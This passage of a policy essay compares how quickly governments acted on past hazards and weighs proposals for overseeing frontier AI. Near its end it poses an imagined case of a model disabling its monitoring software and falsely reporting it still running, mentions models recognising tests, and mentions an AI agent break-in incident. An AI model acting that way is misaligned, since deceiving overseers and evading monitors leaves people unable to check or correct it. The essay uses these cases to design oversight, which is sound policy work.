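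Recognition took almost 11 years. According to *Vienna Convention at 40*, a history by the United Nations Environment Programme, estimates of the likely damage fluctuated widely from year to year, and some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis. A few governments acted anyway, including the United States, which banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which promised "appropriate measures" against the danger but set no limits on CFCs. Twenty countries signed it at the time, and most were slow to ratify it.

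Two months later, British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out that governments could respond at once because the Vienna meeting had already authorised UNEP to start talks on binding controls. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. They therefore took two and a half years from Vienna to agree on binding controls and another 15 months to bring them into force. The worldwide phase-out of CFCs lasted until 2010, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer to return to its pre-1980 state until around the middle of this century.

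### Two treaties after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing at first. Other countries found out two days later, when a Swedish power station detected the radiation. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and another on emergency assistance. The reporting convention took effect on 27 October, six months after the accident.

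OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) calls the four months of negotiation unprecedented, but the negotiators built on earlier work. IAEA members had given up on an agreement about emergency assistance in the 1960s. They returned to the subject after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, decided that a binding treaty would take too long, and issued voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985, which gave the negotiators of 1986 a basis for the treaties. The duty to report accidents came seven and a half years after Three Mile Island. IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) required only three states to agree to be bound before it took effect.

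After Chernobyl, governments put off the harder question of whether reactors were safe enough. In *International convention on nuclear safety*, Jankowitsch and Flakus trace the treaty on reactor safety back to a conference in September 1991, more than five years after the accident. Experts met seven times before governments adopted the text in June 1994. The treaty needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with reactors, and took effect in October 1996. It bound states mainly to general principles and to reviewing one another's reports about every three years. It gave no outside body the power to close a dangerous plant, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

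Chatham House cites Chernobyl as a disaster that made it possible to govern a risk experts had long understood. This is true of the duty to report accidents, which required little of governments, but much less true of reactor safety, where a treaty took longer. The same accident prompted both treaties and the same agency hosted the negotiations, so the difference in speed probably had a lot to do with how much each treaty required.

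### Asbestos and leaded petrol

In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp, glass-like particles of asbestos dust injured workers' lungs. A year later, Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, a London doctor saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked his story, and a government inquiry in 1906 left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In 1930, an official study of 363 workers found that 66% of those employed for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a lung disease.

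Britain then took only a year to introduce the world's first rules on asbestos dust. But inspectors brought just two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968, and the rules did not cover workers who used asbestos products, such as insulation fitters, who were often at greater risk. New regulations followed in 1969. In 1998, a century after Deane's report, the government decided to ban white asbestos, the last type still in use. The speed with which the 1931 rules passed is therefore a poor guide to how quickly Britain acted overall.

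The long delay between asbestos exposure and disease made the harm harder to recognise. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after exposure, and mesothelioma, another cancer, after about 40. By the time a study could detect the harm, factories had changed their dust controls, so nobody could yet say how dangerous the new conditions were.

Leaded petrol caused a visible disaster almost at once. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Thomas Midgley, chief chemist at General Motors, replied that the average street would probably be free of lead, but admitted that the company had no experimental data. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant died of lead poisoning, some after hallucinating. Newspapers covered the deaths prominently, and New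 York banned the fuel.

The alarm over leaded petrol soon passed. The US government held a one-day conference in 1925, a committee of experts then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. For decades afterwards, almost nobody outside the industry studied the risk. In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered companies to reduce lead in petrol. The industry challenged the rules in court and lost, but American drivers could still buy leaded petrol until the end of 1995. In 2002, 117 countries were still using it. The UN Environment Programme reports that Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

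The case of leaded petrol is a reason to doubt that a disaster will prompt action. The deaths of 1924 drew attention to the workers who made the lead additive, so the companies could present the problem as one of factory safety. The much larger danger was to children breathing exhaust fumes, and that harm built up too gradually to make headlines.

### The AI Act and Britain's AI institute

The European Commission described the risks of AI in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, and the member states gave final approval on 21 May 2024. Companies were due to meet the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026. The EU has since postponed that date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, largely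 because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. The high-risk duties will therefore take effect at least 42 months after final approval, a longer wait than the 37 months between proposal and approval.

Parts of the process moved faster. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, but legislators added rules for them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after the release. The amendment that delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems took only eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. The EU can evidently legislate quickly when a deadline is close, at least to postpone obligations.

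The British government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The institute published its first test results in May 2024. It could start quickly because it had no power to compel anyone and so needed no legislation. This also means it can't order a developer to remove a danger it finds.

The table shows how long each case took. Recognition runs from the first clear warning to the point when governments or official bodies accepted that there was a problem. Set-up ends when the rule took effect, except in the asbestos case, where it ends when Britain tightened its rules, and the leaded petrol case, where it ends when the United States finished removing the lead.

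| Measure | Recognition | Decision | Set-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report nuclear accidents | 2 days | 5 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| Britain's AI institute | 5 months, including the decision | – | 13 months | 18 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | At least 14 months | 37 months | 42 months | Nearly 8 years |
| Nuclear safety convention | 2 days | 8 years | 2 years 4 months | 10.5 years |
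| Limits on CFCs | Nearly 11 years | 2.5 years | 15 months | 14.5 years |
| Asbestos dust rules in Britain | 32 years | 1 year | 38 years | 71 years |
| Removal of lead from American petrol | 51 years | 2.5 years | 20 years | About 74 years |

### The trouble with famous cases

Famous cases of delay may not be typical. The studies of asbestos and lead both come from collections for which the European Environment Agency asked experts on known hazards to look back for early warnings. A danger that officials dealt with quietly within two years would have attracted little attention. Hindsight also makes the delays look longer. Deane listed four dusty trades in 1898, and her remark about asbestos stands out now because historians know what followed. If recognition begins with the 1930 study instead, Britain had rules on paper within a year.

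There is also a bias in the other direction, which makes institutions look faster than they are. Any table of completed cases leaves out the dangers that governments never dealt with, because those have no end date.

For these reasons, the average of the table would mean very little. A better estimate would need a sample chosen without regard to the outcome, such as every safety law proposed in a given year, followed until each one took effect or failed. Still, governments can go from an accident to binding international law in six months, as they did with the reporting treaty. Comparing similar cases, such as the two nuclear treaties, or CFCs and leaded petrol, is also more informative than averaging them.

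### What speeds up action, and how much of it AI has

Midgley, who promoted leaded petrol, later invented CFCs, and the chemical company DuPont made both products. A few companies controlled production of each, and some alternatives existed. Ethanol could also stop engine knock, the problem that lead solved, but Needleman and Gee say that it was likely to be much less profitable. DuPont, by contrast, could expect to sell replacements for CFCs, and it announced its support for international limits in 1986. A change in business interests also helped the phase-out of lead. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet pollution rules, and lead ruins the converters, as the Oxford Lead Symposium notes.

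Having few producers therefore helps only if those companies can accept the rule. If they can't, being few makes it easier for them to organise against it. In the 1920s, General Motors paid a government bureau to test leaded petrol on animals, and the company that made the additive gained the right to approve draft reports before publication.

Few companies build frontier AI, so a rule would need to cover only a few firms, at least until openly available models catch up. But these companies have no obvious substitute to sell, because a developer that withholds its most capable model can offer only a weaker one, and its customers may go to a rival. Some risky practices do have substitutes. For example, a company can test agents on isolated machines instead of on networks connected to the internet. Rules about how companies test models could therefore come sooner than limits on what they may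 build.

How quickly institutions act also depends strongly on whether they can measure the danger. Any country with the right instruments could detect the radiation from Chernobyl, and British scientists had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s. Asbestos had no comparable early signal. Some AI risks can be measured well, since a break-in by an AI agent leaves records that investigators can check. But nobody has agreed on a test for when a model becomes too dangerous to control. Disputed forecasts could therefore delay action on AI, as they did on CFCs. Casper and colleagues note that industries also used scientific uncertainty to delay rules on acid rain.

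Institutions that already exist can respond to a crisis faster because nobody has to create them first. The IAEA could call a special session in 1986, and finance ministries could use powers they already had in 2008. Governments now have AI security institutes, and the EU has an AI Office with legal powers, but no international agency has authority over frontier models. The United States, where most of these models come from, used clear emergency powers to restrict access to chips in November 2026, but it has no equally clear emergency powers over the models themselves.

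Treaty drafters can also influence how soon a treaty takes effect by choosing how many countries must ratify it first. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, so it could not start without the major consumers. An agreement to report AI incidents could begin with three governments, as the agreement to report nuclear accidents did, because each extra member makes it more useful and early members lose little. A limit on frontier development would need both the United States and China, so a low threshold would not help much.

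Conditions therefore favour fast action on AI reporting and on some rules for testing. They are much less favourable for limits on capabilities, because companies have no substitute to turn to, experts have not agreed on the point at which capabilities become dangerous, and no international body could enforce the limits.

### What a delay costs at AI's pace

A simple calculation shows how far the technology could move during a delay. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, then over a lead time of *L* months it grows by a factor of

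2^(*L*/*d*)

A law that takes 24 months spans six doublings if the doubling time *d* is four months, close to METR's recent estimate, and about 3.4 if *d* is seven months, its older estimate.

| Lead time | Example | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Duty to report nuclear accidents | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 18 months | Britain's AI institute | 23-fold | 6-fold |
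| 24 months | A fairly quick law | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 42 months | Set-up of the AI Act's high-risk duties | 1,400-fold | 64-fold |

Because the growth is exponential, halving a delay more than halves the growth that occurs during it. On the faster trend, cutting the time a law takes from 24 months to 12 would reduce the increase over that period from 64-fold to 8-fold. This is a strong reason to do slow work, such as writing technical standards, while legislators are still debating.

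These figures do not measure danger, however, since a model that can complete a task 64 times as long is not 64 times as harmful. A model might give a novice the missing step towards a pathogen in a short answer, or could spend weeks writing harmless accounting software. METR's 50% success rate is also a poor guide to misuse, because a criminal who can try a thousand times may need only one success. The harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

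Shortages could also slow the trend, and automating AI research could speed it up. The 1,400-fold figure therefore mainly shows the risk of extrapolating too far.

Over shorter periods, which of the two trends holds can decide whether a law comes in time. Suppose that models become dangerous in some respect once they can complete tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from the 12 hours METR estimated for February 2026, they would reach this point in the summer of 2028 on the faster trend and in mid-2030 on the slower one. If legislators began work on a law in December 2026 and it took 24 months, it would take effect in December 2028, a few months too late on the faster trend and about a year and a half early on the slower one.

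## Building governments' capacity to know and decide

A government that can't tell which trend AI will follow can still do the slow work now, so that a later law takes 12 months instead of 24. Winter and Bullock base their approach, radical optionality, on this idea. They want governments to avoid heavy rules in the short term while hiring experts, gathering information and preparing the legal authority they may need.

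Their case rests on four assumptions. The first two, described earlier, are that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and that institutions to oversee it take years to build. The third is that nobody knows what the technology will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to manage either. The fourth is that such a powerful technology, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.

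Winter and Bullock don't defend the ten-year claim. The slowness of institutions could also count against their argument, because if transformative AI comes before the capacity is ready, preparation will be late too.

### Against the market and against early rules

Winter and Bullock accept much of the case for leaving AI to the market, including the complaint that regulators made nuclear power too expensive. But nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes nearly as important to armies as those weapons, governments will step in whatever their principles, and an unprepared government may harm the industry without protecting the public. Companies therefore have their own reason to want competent regulators. Winter and Bullock also doubt that the industry could govern itself, because companies that agreed on a safety standard couldn't force a defector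 to follow it.

People who want strict rules now often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its strictest form, it forbids an activity until someone proves it safe, which would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. A subtler version holds that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian states. With enormous stakes on both sides, they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. That is weak evidence here, because humanity has survived every technology in the historical record.

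Their objection to writing detailed rules in advance is stronger. California's vetoed AI safety bill of 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still not have covered this model, which was close to the frontier. Changing the threshold would have taken a new law.

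### What governments would build

The first measures concern information. A transparency rule requires a company to publish something, such as its safety policy, so that researchers and journalists can examine it. A reporting rule requires the company to give information to an agency in confidence, which suits trade secrets and dangerous details. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that covered test results and the security of model weights. Winter and Bullock estimated that complying would mean about five companies each sending one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

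Incident reporting extends this to accidents and near misses. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government was still only considering a reporting duty, which might apply to operators of essential services rather than AI companies. That would leave out the people who know most about an incident. Hugging Face could report that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI could explain what its agents had been told to do, and the victim of a near miss may never learn of it.

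Governments also need someone to investigate AI incidents. Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, proposes an AI counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. The board investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines. Britain has started on something similar, with £40 million in its 2026 Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. In the US, the president's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make recommendations, and its subjects include how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

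Whistleblower laws can help governments learn what companies leave out of their reports. California already protects employees who report a breach of the law, but an AI model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. Anthropic said its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released such a model legally and without warning. California's newer AI law protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. A bipartisan Senate bill from Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. American railway workers already have similar protection. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not those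 who report dangers that break no law.

Information then has to reach the right office. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its announcement. Winter and Bullock want secure channels for sharing information within governments and between allies. They also want clearer competition law, so that developers can share safety findings without fear of prosecution.

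Their remaining measures preserve the ability to act later. Legislators would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, which is quicker than amending a law but gives unelected officials more influence. Governments would write security standards for model weights and require them in public contracts, because a government can't delay a dangerous model once a foreign state has stolen it. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had agreed on a federal replacement. It passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a mistaken ban on state rules could last for years. Testing and hiring, which they consider most important, depend on public bodies that already exist.

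### What a billion dollars would have to achieve

Winter and Bullock would spend "an almost unlimited amount" on all this. A simple example helps to test that claim. Suppose that capacity costs $1 billion, that there is a 10% chance a government will need it, and that it would then prevent half of a $100 billion loss. The expected gain is

0.10 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $5 billion

After subtracting the $1 billion cost, $4 billion remains. The investment breaks even if the chance of needing it is 2%, because 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion. These figures are invented, but the cost is realistic. IFP estimates that the American testing centre could do its whole job for $84 million a year, so $1 billion would run it for almost 12 years.

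The example assumes that the capacity is ready in time and that those in power use it. If the chance of both is only 50%, the expected gain falls to $2.5 billion, and below 20% it is less than the investment. The example also leaves out abuse. If a stronger regulator brings a 5% chance of a foolish or vindictive rule that costs the country $50 billion in lost benefits, that adds $2.5 billion in expected cost. The investment is still worthwhile with either problem alone, but both together produce an expected loss of $1 billion.

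Winter and Bullock also claim that if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% would justify the cost "a thousand times over". That requires success to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion measure. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution could involve such sums, but one more testing team would account for only a small part of the outcome. The first billion dollars would also achieve more than the tenth. The example therefore supports a large increase in today's tiny budgets, but not unlimited spending.

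### The bodies that exist

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. It tests models before and after release, studies safeguards and advises ministers. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period the money covers. The institute evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

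AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company's announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies and on the US government's consent. In September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported. AISI's director told MPs that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (2026).

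By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about the episode, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). More money won't solve this problem. AISI also has to answer to its own legislature. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, a committee complained that it had waited almost two months for AISI to respond to a meeting request.

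AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until this autumn. It evaluates models for the Commerce Department and is much weaker than AISI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. IFP's figure of $15 million for 2026 includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By November, CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

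IFP reached its figure of $84 million by pricing every relevant task in the administration's AI Action Plan. A minimal version would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the White House requested for 2027. If the United States spent the same share of its budget on testing as Britain does, CAISI would receive $850 million.

Congress has moved slowly towards paying more. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but a procedural ceiling limited its funding to $20 million. In November, House Republicans hoped to pass a bill with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before they lost their majority in January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If that bill passed, Congress would still have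 to appropriate the money.

Funding may not be CAISSI's main problem, because America could pay for the capacity and officials could still fail to use it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration blocked foreign access to them. Presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over the decision, and Transformer found that the test results had little influence. No one in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

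The EU's AI Office has the opposite strengths. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding, industrial policy and much else. The Commission funds the office largely through its Digital Europe programme. Winter and Bullock say that the EU struggles to hire AI experts, and suggest cutting hiring delays and resisting pressure to balance recruits by nationality. In a June interview, they warned that Europe might regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules (summarised in Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*).

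The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and review existing research in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel can give governments without their own experts a common account of the evidence. It has no laboratory and no right to see unreleased models. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

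| Body | People | Access to unreleased models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary, and open to American pressure | None |
| US CAISSI | Less than a third of AISI's staff | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | Over 125, across all its tasks | Can demand information and test models on the EU market | Orders and fines |
| UN panel | 40 experts | None | None |

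All these bodies are small compared with the companies they study. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024, more than 50 times AISI's present yearly budget. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so governments don't need to match this spending, but they do have to compete with the companies for the same people. IFP's budget is based on a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, while Bullock (2026) mentions offers from Meta to top researchers of at least $1 billion, each enough to cover CAISSI's yearly allocation for at least a century.

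Governments can't outbid private employers for experts, though some experts will accept less pay for work that matters to them. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency. Watney proposes something similar, with security clearances arranged in advance. Reservists would know the newest systems, but they might have to judge their own employers.

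### Does it suit the industry too well?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a stronger CAISSI. This is a reason for suspicion, because a developer that wanted to delay regulation as long as possible could support almost all of radical optionality. Under that programme, taxpayers bear most of the cost, companies face what Winter and Bullock call negligible burdens, and substantive rules come later or never. Meanwhile, the companies grow richer and their products become harder to restrict.

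Winter and Bullock answer that their measures have a chance of passing while a ban does not, and that people who want stricter rules can support both. Events since April 2026 mostly support their view, since bills to ban superintelligence have stayed in committee. But funding for CAISSI hasn't passed either, and legislators can use the easiest bill as an excuse not to pass any other. One safeguard would be a duty to give a testing body the access it needs, which would take effect if the body hadn't received that access by a set date.

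Another, more innocent explanation for industry support is that a company expecting a public backlash would prefer a competent regulator. A useful test of a company's motives is whether it still supports measures that could harm its interests, such as protection for whistleblowers or publication of unflattering test results.

### Who decides, and on what signal

Bullock concedes he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers, or that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to justify using them. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their programme. They point to a dispute in which the Pentagon appeared to punish Anthropic for lawful positions the company had taken in a contract negotiation. The Pentagon used or threatened to use tools that a government might need in a real emergency, such as excluding a company from defence supply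 chains.

Their caution makes abuse less likely, but an agency could discover that a model was out of control and have no power to do anything except report it. Chatham House prefers powers drafted in advance, with judicial limits. Some such power seems necessary for an agency to use what it knows in an emergency that lasts days.

Winter and Bullock support if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. With a condition such as "AI becomes uncontrollable", people would argue during a crisis about whether it had been met. An event that investigators can verify, such as an agent breaking into a computer outside its test, would work better. Legislators could then decide the consequence before a crisis, and the testing body would only have to establish whether the event took place. A court could review both the consequence and the finding.

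This arrangement needs testers whom a president can't easily overrule. In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had, because CAISSI no longer publishes its assessments.

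### Is there still time to build?

Britain's institute took 13 months from announcement to first test results, which is the best evidence that a government can build testing capacity quickly. If Congress funded CAISSI properly in January 2027 and it grew as fast, it would be ready in early 2028. In the earlier example, AI becomes dangerous once it can do a year's work. CAISSI would be ready a few months before that point on the faster trend and more than two years before it on the slower one.

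Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of recursive self-improvement beginning within 12 to 24 months. On that timeline, a new agency would barely have finished hiring when self-improvement began. But some of the capacity that Winter and Bullock want could be built sooner. Congress could protect whistleblowers with a short bill, and a reporting rule for five companies would need few staff. Confidential test facilities and experienced investigators take longer, so governments should start on those at once, without waiting for the quicker measures to pass.

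### Rehearsing the decision

Staff and powers don't guarantee good judgement. In a scenario exercise, officials work through an imagined crisis, such as the theft of a model's weights, and discover which decisions nobody has the authority to make. Adding quantified forecasts makes them commit to something they can check. Before the exercise, each participant gives a probability for specific events, for example that an AI agent will disrupt a hospital network within a year. The organisers later score each answer with

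(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the probability given and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who said 80% before an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who said 30% scores 0.49, so lower is better. Over many questions, the scores show whose judgement deserves more weight. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two methods in 2020. Scenarios suggest what to ask, and forecasts on early indicators show which scenario is becoming more likely.

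The evidence for forecasting is fairly good. In a large tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, about an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy by 6 to 11%. But most of the questions were about geopolitical events within the next year, and AI has been harder to forecast. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so officials who relied on these forecasts would have been reassured when they should have been preparing.

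Governments can find real problems through exercises and still not fix them. In 2016, Britain's Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and found that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe one. By June 2020, with COVID-19 already widespread, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. One case doesn't prove that exercises fail, but it suggests that organisers should assign each finding to a named official, with a deadline and a budget, before the exercise ends.

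### Rules that expect revision

Adaptive risk management treats a policy as provisional. A public body decides in advance what it will measure, which measurements will make it change course, and what it will do then. For example, in 2012 the Environment Agency published a flood plan for London and the Thames Estuary that set out several possible courses of action and a list of indicators to monitor, including sea level. The plan originally called for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2065. After a ten-year review, the agency brought the date forward to 2050.

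The plan clearly changed a decision while there was still time to act on it. This doesn't show that adaptive plans produce better results in general, because nobody has managed the same estuary under an ordinary plan for comparison, and the new defences won't be tested for decades. Planned reviews can also be delayed. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency has often missed the deadline.

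AI rules would need a much shorter review cycle. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 33,000-fold between reviews five years apart, but only 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. A body with AISI's staff could manage a quarterly review, but CAISSI, on its present budget, would have to choose between reviewing the rules and testing the models.

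## Which binding rules are proposed, at home and between states

Quarterly tests of AI models change little unless somebody has to act on the results. American proposals for binding rules differ on whether the developer, a private auditor, a cabinet secretary or a new federal department should have to act. They also differ on what would trigger action and how officials could update the rules as the technology changes.

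An imagined case helps to compare these proposals. One Monday, a large developer tests a model on an isolated network, a week before its planned release. The model switches off the software that monitors it, then reports that the software is still running. The company used 3 × 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train the model, and nobody outside the company knows about the failed test. The comparison assumes that each proposal in turn is law, with all its officials and auditors in place.

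### What applies now

At present, the federal government lets the company decide whether to show officials the failed test. The Standard reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, although it includes some national security measures. The order appears to be the June one that led to the voluntary reviews.

Supporters of this arrangement fear that licences would give officials a veto over every new model and let China catch up. But the arrangement leaves the decision to the party that loses most by waiting. The order also binds only federal agencies, so it can't stop Congress from requiring licences, though the president who signed it can veto such a bill.

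Some US states go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a summary of the results of their tests for catastrophic risk. A company whose model failed those tests would have to disclose the failure, but could still release the model if its own framework allowed that. Amodei describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws too.

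### Duties that follow from a measurement

A test result could also trigger the if-then rules that Winter and Bullock support. For example, legislators might require a model that disables its monitoring in a standard test to stay on isolated machines until an outside tester confirms a fix. In the imagined case, that duty would begin on Monday. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with a similar structure. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards is in place.

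How strict the duty should be depends on how reliable the test is. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. On average it would fail 3.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so a model that failed would have a 27% chance of being dangerous. That is enough to justify holding the model back for a few weeks while someone else repeats the test, but not to justify a permanent ban.

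On average, 1.5 of the five dangerous models would pass. A second test would help only if it had different weaknesses, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the other.

A threshold written today may measure the wrong thing next year. Legislators could address this by writing the duty into law and letting an agency replace the test. A harder problem is that a developer trying to meet a release date has a reason to test late or leniently. The rule would have to set the timing of tests and require outsiders to run them.

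### Private auditors with a public licence

The government could find those outsiders by licensing private bodies to examine developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, lets the state approve such bodies and gives developers they certify some protection in lawsuits. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Governor Newsom had signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

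The most detailed federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. They would also examine models used only inside the company. The text is dated 22 July, a day after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the rules on internal use probably predate that admission.

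In the imagined case, a lot depends on what the auditor happens to ask. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the definition leaves out deception during a test designed to provoke it. The company must give the IVO what it requests, but doesn't have to disclose a failed test unasked.

If the IVO learns of the failure on Monday and at once finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce by Thursday. If it decides only that its last favourable report no longer holds, it has seven days to report this, so the deadline falls on release day. The company then has up to three weeks to send the government its response and the auditor's opinion of that response, while customers are already using the model.

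The standard auditors must apply is also surprisingly loose, since safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of killing 100,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives, or $50 billion at $10 million a life, so an auditor could approve the model. The bill neither requires nor rules out this calculation.

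Developers would choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants more work a reason to be lenient. The bill has some protection against this. Reports go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit them first, whereas the makers of leaded petrol could. An IVO can also lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But people harmed by such a model could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct, and officials may hesitate to close an IVO if there are only two or three.

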